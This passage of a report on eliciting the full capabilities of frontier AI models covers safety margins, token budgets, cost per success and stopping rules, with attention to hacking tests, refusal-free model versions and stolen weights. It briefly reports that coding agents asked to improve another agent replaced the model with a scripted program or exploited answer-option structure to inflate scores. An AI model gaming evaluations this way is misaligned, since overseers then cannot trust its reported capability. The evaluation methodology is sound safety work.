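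*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a lower figure, Anthropic's informal estimate that these methods improve efficiency threefold a year. The paper also notes that nearly all the methods behind its data date from 2022 and 2023.

Two more recent papers develop the idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies the unit to training algorithms and lets a method's value vary with the amount of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the high scores that models reach after further training, given their initial training compute. The gap between a model's scores before and after further training depends on the task.

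### Models that a developer cannot take back

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict what customers do with it and test it again when a better elicitation method appears. A claim that the model lacks a capability therefore only has to hold until the next test. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers who monitor how customers use a model, and block risky uses, may need a smaller safety buffer.

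If the weights are public, the developer can retest the model but can't remove the copies, so the claim about the model's capabilities has to hold for as long as someone could gain from using a copy.

Theft of a model's weights puts a developer in the same position. One participant in an online forum described a scenario in which a company tests a new model with the best elicitation it has, and the results don't look alarming. North Korea immediately steals the weights, and two years later elicitation has improved so much that its copy is a substantial danger.

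In this scenario, underestimating the model's abilities made the theft easier, because the company would have guarded the weights much better if the model had scored higher. Retesting after two years would show the company how capable the stolen model was, but it would be too late to prevent the theft.

The participant was replying to someone who thought that evaluators already have a method that is hard to beat by much. They fine-tune the model on worked examples written by experts and give it many attempts at each task. On this view, later improvements would be smaller than the gap between the best hosted models and the best public ones. People who later improved a public model would then not get beyond what evaluators had already seen in a hosted one, so the evaluators would have had a warning. The argument weakens when the best models are public, as its proponent conceded, and also when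 someone steals one of the best models.

A better reply may be that the stolen model will go out of date. After two years, freely available models might do everything it could, so the theft would add little to the danger. That depends on how fast they catch up, and anyone who relies on this reply assumes that they are safe to publish.

Old models can also benefit from newer ones. Davidson and colleagues describe a method in which a small model learns from detailed explanations written by a larger one, which improves it about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. They point out that nobody can use this method on the largest models of the day, because there is no better model to teach them. If a leading model is stolen this year, however, several better models may well be available to teach it in two years.

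### Choosing a safety margin

The usual remedy is to add a buffer to the measured score, as AI Lab Watch called for. Davidson and colleagues also recommend a buffer and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and treated the threshold as reached when the model passed half of the tasks. Under METR's 2024 example protocol, evaluators adjust the measured score for what the model might do after, for instance, several more months of elicitation, then compare the adjusted score with the threshold.

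The hard part is choosing the size of the adjustment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 25% on this point because the company promised in its framework to account for the uncertainty but did not state how large a buffer it would use.

METR (2024) tried to measure the right size for the safety margin in a short research outline, published that March with its elicitation guidelines. It ran a series of agents on 195 tasks that had not been used to develop them, such as writing programs, repairing servers and answering questions with a web browser. Raw GPT-4, not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of the tasks with a basic scaffold. OpenAI's June 2023 version solved 30%.

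METR then kept that version fixed and improved the scaffold. The most elaborate scaffold offered more tools and had the model suggest eight actions at each step. A second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. This agent solved 38%. The eight-point gain was not statistically significant, so the true gain could be zero or well above eight points.

METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's abilities dramatically once its developer has trained it competently for this kind of work. But it still expected substantial room for improvement, because it had left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface. It also thought OpenAI might have done less to optimise dangerous abilities than the ordinary ones in the test, which would leave more room for easy gains.

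A developer could use the compute-equivalent gain to set the margin. The invented model from earlier scored 44% on 100 hacking tasks, against a threshold of 50%. Suppose a smaller model from the same family, trained with a tenth of the compute, scored 36% under the same elicitation. Tenfold more training compute then adds 8 points, and a compute-equivalent gain of *g* adds 8 × log₁₀(*g*) points. If the developer allows for a future method with a gain of 5, the margin is 5.6 points and the model passes at 49.6%. If the developer allows for a gain of 20, the margin is 10.4 points and the model fails at 54.4%.

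The yearly estimates give a rough idea of what the developer should expect if someone steals this model and keeps it for two years.

| Assumed gain each year | Equivalent increase in training compute after two years | Points added | Projected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Anthropic's informal estimate) | 9 times | 7.6 | 51.6% |
| 4 times (Lifland and colleagues, low) | 16 times | 9.6 | 53.6% |
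| 10 times (Lifland and colleagues, central) | 100 times | 16.0 | 60.0% |
| 40 times (Lifland and colleagues, high) | 1,600 times | 25.6 | 69.6% |

The model ends up over the threshold in every row. After one year, it would still be under the threshold at a yearly factor of 3 or 4, but over it at 10 or 40.

### Why past gains may not predict the next one

The example assumes that a developer can convert training compute into points, and this conversion can go badly wrong. On ITBench, GPT-5.4-mini scored 33.1% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% without the new scaffold. The *StarHarness* scaffold raised the mini's score by 46 points, nearly seven times the gap between the two models. A developer who had based the margin on that gap, or borrowed METR's eight points, would have set it far too low.

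METR's figure came from other tasks and older models, so the comparison shows that a gain on one set of tasks reveals little about another, not that METR measured badly. *WHALE* (2026) reports that an automated search for better scaffolds raised a model's accuracy at retrieving documents from 26.88% to 60.61%. In mathematics, the same kind of search reached only 0.42%, while further training reached 15.42%.

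Gains also differ between models on the same task. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes nine attempts to improve scaffolds for a planning benchmark, most of them with different models. Four produced clear gains, but three models gained nothing because their plans were too poor for a better scaffold to help. If this holds more widely, evaluators who found no gain with one model can't assume the same for a more capable successor.

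A model that starts with a very high score may have less to gain. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a search for better scaffolds for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 70.8% of a set of command-line tasks. None of the ten new scaffolds beat that score. The paper attributes this to the benchmark and the model, arguing that stronger models need less scaffolding. Ten failures are weak evidence for that conclusion, and GPT-5.5 gained 28 points on ITBench even though it started out stronger than the other models.

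METR's staff developed their scaffolds by hand over about a year, and most of the published estimates rest on methods that researchers invented one at a time in 2022 and 2023. By 2026, software could propose and test improvements automatically and keep those that worked, which probably makes large gains easier to find. This works best where a program can check the result. Chollet and colleagues argue that general-purpose improvement through refinement requires such feedback. In hacking, a program can check immediately whether an attempt to break into a computer worked. Checking a step in making a pathogen may take weeks in a laboratory, so gains after release could come more slowly there.

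Published results are probably also a biased guide. Researchers tend to report the tests on which a new method does best, which would make future gains on a typical task look larger than they will be. But people with a dangerous purpose have no reason to publish the methods that work for them.

One argument for keeping margins modest is that improvement must eventually slow down. Lifland and colleagues think it would be practically impossible to find methods that make the 2019 model GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. But a developer can't tell where a new model's limit is. Under a 50% threshold, a margin large enough to cover the biggest gain on ITBench, 46 points, would clear only models that scored below 4%. That rule would hold back many harmless models, and few developers would accept it.

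The margin for a hosted model has to cover only the methods that appear in the months before its next test. If the weights are published, the margin has to cover every method that anyone will invent while the model is still worth using, and nobody has data on how large it would need to be.

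## Test-time compute as a measure of effort

Evaluators can't test methods that don't exist yet, but they can choose how much computing a model gets with the methods they have. Computing is the easiest part of elicitation to measure, because a program can log every token a model reads or writes. Of all the measures of effort, it is probably the best candidate for a stopping rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent much of 2026 studying how scores change when the token limit rises.

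### Long runs and repeated runs

Evaluators can use a larger compute budget serially, on one long run in which the model explores and corrects its mistakes. They can also use it in parallel, on several shorter runs that each start from scratch, and count the task as solved if any run succeeds.

Suppose evaluators have ten million tokens for one break-in exercise. If the model succeeds 20% of the time within two million tokens, five separate runs give it a 67% chance of at least one success. If the exercise takes six million tokens of continuous work, all five runs will fail, and only a longer run can succeed. Long runs usually rely on compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary so that the rest fits in the model's context window.

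A capability curve plots a model's score against the test-time compute it was allowed. Evaluators don't have to repeat the whole test at every budget to draw one. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from AISI, gave each run a very large budget and noted how many tokens it had used when it first succeeded. For a pass-or-fail test, the score at any smaller budget *t* is then:

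score at *t* = (runs that first succeeded within *t* tokens) ÷ (all runs)

If 12 of 100 runs succeed within one million tokens and 9 more succeed within ten million, the score is 12% at one million and 21% at ten million.

This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. In a July review of ways to measure what AI agents can do, METR (2026) points out that people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that agents should ideally know their budget too. A model that knew it had only one million tokens might hurry and do better at that budget than the curve suggests.

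### What more tokens bought

AISI published its first results in March 2026 with Irregular, which also tests models on hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that extra budget had rarely helped older models, which soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from errors. Models released from about November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

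AISI gave each run up to 50 million tokens. About 8% of its tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. An average run cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, five runs at each of the 71 exercises in AISI's full suite would cost about $3,550 per model, a small sum for a company that trains such models.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at two million tokens might solve 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, at 5.4 points each. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at about 660 million tokens.

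A curve of this kind has no natural stopping point. Going from 50 million to 51 million tokens adds about 0.15 points, so evaluators who measure the gain per extra million tokens would see a plateau, while those who measure the gain per doubling would see a steady rise.

McFadyen and colleagues then ran a larger and more uniform study of six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Every model used the same simple scaffold, with compaction and up to 999 submissions per run. Each model attempted each task ten times, and in five of those runs it was told whether its answers were right. They also reanalysed AISI's data from two hacking tests.

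They compared the score at their largest budget with the score at the largest budget that other evaluators commonly publish.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Largest budget in the study | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
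| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the top two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems.

The software figures are much smaller than the one AISI published in July. *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. Both results can be right, because one million tokens is near the low end of the usual range and the table starts from the high end.

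AISI did not specify whether the 25% gain was in percentage points or relative to the original score. On TerminalBench, a single run with ten million tokens solved about 66% of tasks on average. If the whole 25% applied there, the score at one million tokens was about 41% if the gain was in percentage points, or 53% if it was relative. The 8% from March is a share of tasks, so it doesn't have this ambiguity.

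The token limit has a larger effect on time horizons. AISI defines a model's time horizon as the length of hacking task, measured by how long an expert would take, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly two hours to 14 hours. One recent model's estimate rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so a low limit also understates the rate of progress.

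The 14-hour figure is not very reliable. The longest task in the suite in May took an expert 12 hours, so the figure probably extrapolates beyond anything the models attempted. Most of the human times are also experts' guesses rather than measurements.

Long tasks are the first to fail under a low token limit because they need more tokens. AISI found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week.

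The clearest case is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. AISI researchers included it in a cyber-range study published in March 2026, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, summarises the study as finding that performance would probably keep improving with larger budgets.

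McFadyen and colleagues applied a stricter definition to data from this range and found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had stopped improving at a low level, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had stopped at a high level. Mythos Preview may have stopped mainly because it had little of the test left to complete.

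### Tests where more tokens did not help

On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit, and little where feedback is weak. Earlier research by Brown and colleagues, which METR quotes, fits this explanation. The share of problems solved kept rising across four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts when an automatic checker was available, but common ways of choosing among the answers without one stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

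The joint test that government institutes from several countries ran for a January 2026 report is harder to explain in this way, because it included hacking tasks where agents could check their work. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two unnamed models on two sets of exercises. One model, Model E, hit the 2.5-million-token limit on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set, but doubling the limit to five million tokens brought a negligible gain. Both models reached diminishing returns before one million tokens.

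The transcripts suggest why. In almost 29% of its runs, Model E called the same tool with identical input at least three times in a row, using up its budget without getting closer to a solution. A run that ends at the token limit is therefore weak evidence that a higher limit would help. The test is also weak evidence against AISI's findings, because five million tokens is below the range where AISI saw its late successes, and the two models may have been like the older ones that AISI found made little use of large budgets.

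In *CTFExplorer*, Rani, Milner and colleagues (2026) put 40 vulnerable web services in one environment and had teams of agents look for ways in. When one agent used up its budget, another took over with its notes. They tried budgets of $0.15 per agent with up to ten agents, $0.30 with up to seven, and $1.00 with up to four. GPT-5.2 solved between 55% and 62.5% of the targets under the three settings, and its score did not rise steadily with the budget.

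They concluded that success depends more on good early reasoning than on extra resources. But they changed the budget and the number of agents together, so a gain from one could have hidden a loss from the other. The nominal maximum also rose only from $1.50 to $4.00 per target, which would count as fewer than one and a half doublings under AISI's logarithmic pattern.

Extra spending may affect performance differently in defensive work than in attacks. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, had agents investigate a recorded break-in by searching security logs. Doubling the spending limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. The agent often spent the extra money on more searches after already missing the important record.

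*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it covers. It also estimates that a model trained with a tenth as much compute as another needs about 25 times as much test-time compute to perform as well.

That ratio matters even if every curve flattens eventually. The invented model from earlier scored 44% against a threshold of 50%, and each tenfold increase in training compute added eight points. If the ratio applied to this model, 25 times as many tokens would also add about eight points and raise its score to 52%, unless its curve levelled off first.

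### One cap for different models

If evaluators give every model the same budget, it may be generous for one and tight for another. Kassianik and colleagues showed this on 39 hacking challenges from the Cybench benchmark. They ran each model with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then calculated what it would have scored with a limit of $0.80.

| Model | Solved with an $0.80 limit | Solved with a $2.10 limit |
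|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

A developer with a threshold of 60% would find Claude Opus 4.8 below the threshold under the lower limit but not under the higher one. GPT-5.5 would be over the threshold either way, because it quickly solves most of what it can solve. An evaluator who chose $0.80 after testing GPT-5.5 would have had good evidence that the limit was high enough, but it would have been too low for the next model.

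McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. The newer models also gained less from splitting a budget into separate runs. A plateau measured on an older model is therefore poor evidence of where a newer one will level off.

AISI faces this problem in its own tracking. In May it still limited its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare new models with old ones, though it acknowledged that this understates what the best models can do. It also kept the limit because, without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

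A low cap is reasonable for measuring a trend, but it produces the wrong number for claiming that a model lacks a capability. A developer could report a capped score to a regulator in good faith, and the regulator might not notice the cap, because evaluators often leave out the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources reporting results on these benchmarks gave no token limit.

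### Cost per success

In its March study, AISI also proposed a way to choose a budget, based on a measure from Irregular. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high when the budget is very small, because few runs succeed, and it falls as the budget grows. It then rises as the extra money goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI suggests finding the budget where cost per success is lowest, to measure capability well without overspending.

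Suppose evaluators run one exercise 100 times.

| Limit per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 | $198 | $50 |
| $5 | 20 | $462 | $23 |
| $20 | 35 | $1,542 | $44 |

The cost per success is lowest at a spending limit of $5, where the model succeeds 20% of the time, but at $20 it succeeds 35% of the time. If the capability threshold were 30%, evaluators who stopped at $5 would report that the model was below it. An attacker who needs to get into one particular network would willingly pay $44 for a success, so the $5 limit is useful for saving money but doesn't measure how much the model can do.

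Cost per success has another weakness for negative claims. If no run succeeds, evaluators would have to divide by zero. They can still set a lower limit on it with the rule of three, which puts the success rate below about 3/*n* after *n* independent failures. If each attempt costs *c* dollars, then:

cost per success ≥ *c* ÷ (3/*n*) = (*c* × *n*)/3

The numerator of that fraction is what the evaluators spent, so a team that has spent a given sum without a success can claim only that a success costs, on average, at least a third of that sum. To show that a break-in would cost the hypothetical criminal gang its whole $200,000, the evaluators would have to spend about $600,000 without a success.

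Even then, the gang would have up to a 63% chance of at least one success if it spent everything. To bring that chance below 5%, the evaluators would have to spend nearly 60 times the gang's budget, or about $11.7 million, without succeeding. These figures apply to an attacker who repeats the evaluators' method. They are still useful for estimating the cost of supporting a claim with repeated failure alone, which few evaluators could afford when the attacker is strong.

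### A minimum informative budget

AISI's other answer is still in development. In July it wrote that it was working to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising as compute increases. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach if at least two separate runs solve it, so a single lucky success is not enough.

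This is better than a fixed cap because the budget adapts to each model. It also lets readers tell a weak model from a test that ended too early.

*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) makes a similar idea precise for mathematics questions. It defines the minimum sufficient budget as the smallest token budget at which a model reaches at least 95% of the accuracy it has with no limit, and stays at or above that level at every higher budget. On two sets of routine problems, the smallest budget tested, 256 tokens, was already enough. On AIME, a harder competition, no budget met the definition because some runs never settled on an answer.

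Evaluators can't calculate this minimum from small runs alone, because they first need the score without a limit. They have to do the long runs to learn that shorter ones would have been enough. The result may help them use less compute in later tests of the same model, but they can't assume it holds for a new one. AISI hopes to forecast high-budget scores from lower-budget runs, and it lists this as an open question. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports trials in which its optstop package, which cuts repeat runs short, saved between 57% and 97% of planned runs. A team could use the saved compute for longer runs.

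A curve can also be flat for a long time and then rise. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Evaluators who counted only full completions would have seen a score of zero at one, ten and 20 million tokens, and could have concluded that more compute made no difference. AISI scored each of the 32 steps, so the models' progress was visible long before any of them finished. But evaluators can only score partial progress if they know the steps in advance, and a model may find a route they didn't foresee.

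Any definition of "stopped rising" also needs a cut-off. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the gain over the last doubling of tokens is less than about 0.3 points, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. AISI's 71 exercises with five runs each give 355 runs, so one additional success in the last doubling leaves the curve flat and two make it count as rising. The curves for all ten models they examined on these exercises were still rising at 50 million tokens, but a model could meet this standard with only two late successes.

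### Flat for one scaffold

The best argument for using capability curves as a stopping rule is that if a model's score stays the same over a tenfold increase in tokens, evaluators have good reason to think more tokens wouldn't help and can spend their money elsewhere. Two teams can apply the rule in the same way, and a reader can check the curve. METR describes stopping when the score levels off as common practice, and its time-horizon researchers gave models enough tokens for their success rate to level off. METR also notes that the rule provides no stopping point if the curve never levels off.

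This argument holds for tokens, but the curve is specific to the model and the scaffold it was tested with. Another scaffold can still benefit from tokens that no longer help the first.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the scores of five of the six models levelled off before five million tokens when the models weren't told whether their answers were right. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the budget of one long run evenly across ten shorter runs, the average score rose from 42% to 61%. The higher score counts a question as solved if any of the ten runs finds the answer, so someone without the answer key would still have to pick the right one. This is a limitation for exam questions, but less so for hacking, where it is easy to check whether an attempt worked.

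RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, is a cleaner case because the agent can see its score as it works. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Joel Becker and a co-author at METR explain that the score from a single attempt typically levels off over time, while a scaffold that uses the same model on the same tasks but makes many attempts in turn and keeps the best would keep improving. They had expected the scaffold's curve to level off too, but it did not as they collected more data. An evaluator who had only the single-attempt curve would have stopped too early.

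Sometimes the scaffold ends the run. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times. On HealthBench, this rule ended at least 99.5% of the runs, and almost none used up the ten-million-token budget. The flat stretch of that curve is therefore very little evidence of what a model would do with millions of tokens. The models had probably run out of new answers, but prompting them to criticise their old ones might have produced more.

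In the study by Kassianik and colleagues, DeepSeek v4 Pro gained nothing on Cybench when the analysis raised the spending limit above $0.80, because its runs had stopped at $0.75. The researchers warn against concluding that the model can't use a larger budget.

McFadyen and colleagues limit their own results in the same way. They used one general scaffold throughout and describe their scores as a conservative lower bound. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines a gain as a property of a stated model, scaffold, set of tools and budget together, not of the model alone.

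*A(B, t)*, the best score anyone can get with a given budget at a given date, is at least as high as the highest of all these curves at that budget. Evaluators who have traced one curve to its plateau know only that curve's height. The automated search that nearly doubled GLM-5's score used the same token budget and changed the scaffold. Even unlimited extra tokens in the old scaffold might not have shown that this was possible. Someone had to build a better scaffold or a program to search for one, and a token log doesn't record that work.

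## Skill, time and access

A token budget covers only running an elicitation method. Someone also has to think of the method, and how well they do that depends on their skill, the time they have, and what the developer lets them do with the model, none of which is metered as tokens are.

Suppose a regulator receives two reports on the same model. Both teams used the 40 break-in exercises with the mark at 20, and both report the same total effort.

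| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days | 60 | 60 |
| Token bill | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Staffing | 3 people for 20 working days | 12 people for 5 working days |
| Experience | Years of building scaffolds for hacking | No earlier work with AI agents |
| Refusals | Removed | In place |
| Fine-tuning | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Model's reasoning | Visible in full | Hidden |
| Exercises solved | 21 | 11 |

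Team B's low score probably has more to do with its working conditions than with the model. Some of its runs ended in refusals. Because the reasoning was hidden, its staff often couldn't tell whether the model had misread an error message or given up, so they didn't know what to fix. If the regulator went by the totals, it would still give the two reports equal weight.

Person-days also don't show how much calendar time a team had. If it takes two days to read failed runs, fix the set-up and try again, Team A can do this ten times and Team B only twice, however many people Team B has. METR had two weeks with an early o1-preview, about half the 20 business days that the European code of practice suggests.

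Two teams may have different access even if they think they are testing the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns in its guidance *Best Practice* (2026) that companies hosting the same model may offer materially different capabilities. One company may allow a shorter context than another or run the model at lower numerical precision. The network advises evaluators to compare a small sample of results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

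Weighting time by quality would help account for differences in skill, though nobody knows the right weight. If one expert day counts as five beginner days, for example, Team A's 60 days count as 300 of Team B's. But no weighting can account for differences in access, because extra days don't let a team fine-tune a model when the developer won't allow it.

### Different builders, different scores

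*ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source agents on the same 300 software repairs. All five ran on GPT-4o and differed only in their prompts, tools and workflows. The best solved 147 repairs, and the others solved between 102 and 119. At least one agent solved 184 of the repairs, but only 52 were solved by all five. Part of this spread is probably chance, since a second run of one agent would also solve some new repairs. Still, an evaluator who had built only the weakest agent would have reported 34% for a model that scored 49% with the best one.

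Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, looked for better agent builders by opening the work to anyone. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in March 2025 that AI agents could enter alongside human teams. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges to solve in 48 hours and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade had set the difficulty so that its own agent would solve about half. Seven agents took part, and four of them solved 19 challenges each.

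Those four entries took very different amounts of time. The startup agent CAI used a custom scaffold that had taken developers about 500 hours, while an individual's entry had taken 17 hours. Palisade got the same score using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, off the shelf with a prompt for hacking challenges. Its other agent solved only 14 challenges, using the design that Turtayev and colleagues had developed in five weeks of work on the high-school hacking exercises.

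The 17-hour entry was quick to build partly because its builder started from Claude Code and a published hacking scaffold. Other people had spent far longer building those, and the 17 hours exclude that time. The test may also have been too easy to separate the best agents. CAI ranked above the 17-hour entry because it finished sooner, and harder challenges might have produced a gap in their scores.

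A week later, four agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a competition with 62 challenges. CAI solved 20. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had just tied with CAI, solved five, and Palisade's other two agents solved three and two. Petrov and Volkov explain that about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with an external machine, which Palisade had not designed its scaffold to do. That probably explains only part of the gap, because roughly 20 challenges needed no such connection. The teams also submitted complete agents, so differences between the underlying models may have contributed.

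An evaluator who converted hours into expected scores after the opening event would have concluded that 500 hours were worth no more than 17 hours. After Cyber Apocalypse, the evaluator might have concluded that 500 hours were worth four times as much as a few prompts. The value of an hour depends on what the tasks require and on what others have already built.

### When agents do the eliciting

Person-days are an even worse measure when a model does the work. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues with eight hours on one data-centre chip, the most effective technique ran without human help. After each failed attempt, the model read the record of its actions and rewrote its own prompt before trying again. This worked better than simply repeating the attempt. The computing cost less than $36, not counting the labour of the researchers who wrote the program.

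They also fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful runs. After five passes through this set, it did consistently better on new exercises than the original model. An attacker could do the same without expert examples, but would need access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. Wei and colleagues reviewed seven earlier evaluations, including those in system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic. None had tried prompt rewriting, this kind of self-training or automatic changes to the agent's workflow.

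By late 2026, general-purpose coding agents could do this kind of work with very little instruction. In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave coding agents running on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol a budget of $5, $10 or $25 to improve another agent, which ran on the weaker GPT-5.4-mini. The coding agents could change its prompts, tools and code, and test it on practice tasks. The researchers then scored the resulting agent on tasks the coding agents had not seen.

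The average score for editing spreadsheets rose from 28% to 69%, and the average for answering questions from US Treasury documents rose from 32% to 54%. Earlier work had reported 43% and 46% with instructions written by people. The coding agents beat the human-written instructions on all five benchmarks, but Tsui and colleagues took the human figures from another paper, whose starting scores were somewhat different.

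A $25 budget beat a $5 budget in only two thirds of the comparisons, and by three points on average. At $25, a quarter of the coding agents stopped with more than a fifth of the budget unspent. Knowing that an evaluator had spent five times as much on agent labour would therefore give little reason to expect a better score.

Some of the gains did not come from the model. On a set of household tasks in a text-based game, the score rose from 58% to almost 100% because nearly every coding agent replaced the model with an ordinary program that chose the moves. On multiple-choice mathematics, most of the agents found ways to answer some questions from the structure of the options alone. Evaluators who use an agent for elicitation have to check that the highest-scoring version still uses the model they are testing, or they may credit the model with the program's ability.

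How much a dollar of agent labour achieves also depends on which model does the work. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models at improving other agents' scaffolds, over four tasks and 111 scored runs, and concluded that the benchmark can tell stronger models from weaker ones at this job. *Meta-Harness* (2026), a system in which a coding agent diagnoses failures and rewrites the scaffold, leaves those decisions to the agent so that the system will improve as coding agents do. So $25 of agent labour in 2026 will probably buy less than $25 will a year later, and a report needs to give the agent's name and date as well as its cost.

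Agent labour and extra tokens can also produce the same gains. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite the scaffold of a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, using *Meta-Harness*. When the task was to predict the charges in legal cases, the new scaffold raised the model's score by about 25 points with one attempt per case. With 64 attempts per case, where one success was enough, the gain was only three points. The agent's work had mostly made the model more reliable on cases it could already sometimes solve, and extra attempts would have produced most of those successes.

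Sometimes no number of attempts with the original scaffold would have been enough. In another test, one question asked about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and did not find the relevant document in any of 128 attempts. The new scaffold searched for the person it had just identified and found the document 125 times. Evaluators can't tell from the cost whether more attempts would have produced the same gain, so adding the cost of the agent's work to the cost of the tokens doesn't give a meaningful total.

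### Checklists and outside ratings

Even if nobody can convert skill, time and access into one number, evaluators can agree on how to work and what to record. In July 2025, the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* described a checklist that the institute had developed over two months to make its own teams' elicitation more consistent. The checklist covers choosing a fair baseline, running a pilot and keeping test material out of the practice data. Researchers also record methods that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them.

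The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. For the craft, it offers guidance on fixing glaring failures, using tools and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. A team can exhaust only the techniques it knows, and an experienced team knows more, so two teams could complete the checklist honestly and still get very different scores. The institute treats the more creative parts of elicitation as "evolving norms" and has set up a working group to coordinate them.

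The international network's guidance goes further on documentation, recommending that evaluators record every change they made, the reason for it and its effect on the results, along with the settings they discarded. They should also report the model's reasoning effort, whether its safeguards were on, and any attempts to bypass them. The network suggests using two to five test items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. It calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guidance mainly covers tests with automatic grading and leaves problems specific to AI agents to other documents.

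*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published safety policies. One criterion was whether a company justified its elicitation as comprehensive enough to match what attackers would do. The highest score was 90%, Anthropic got 75%, and five companies got zero. On another criterion, having outsiders vet the test protocols, no company scored above 25%. The ratings cover what companies promised in writing, so they may not reflect how well a company elicits capabilities in practice.

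In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight companies had disclosed about particular models with the European code's requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation. Its entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud was "Not Mentioned".

The other three disclosed different things. Anthropic reported using flexible token limits in its hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and refusal-free versions of the model in its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also said it changed prompts after studying failures. Google DeepMind reported scaffolds, tools and the number of attempts, such as 10 to 50 in hacking tests. OpenAI wrote that it used refusal-free versions, scaffolds and prompting where relevant, but did not specify which evaluations used which technique. A reader who sees a low score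 on one of OpenAI's biology tests can't tell whether the version tested could refuse to answer.

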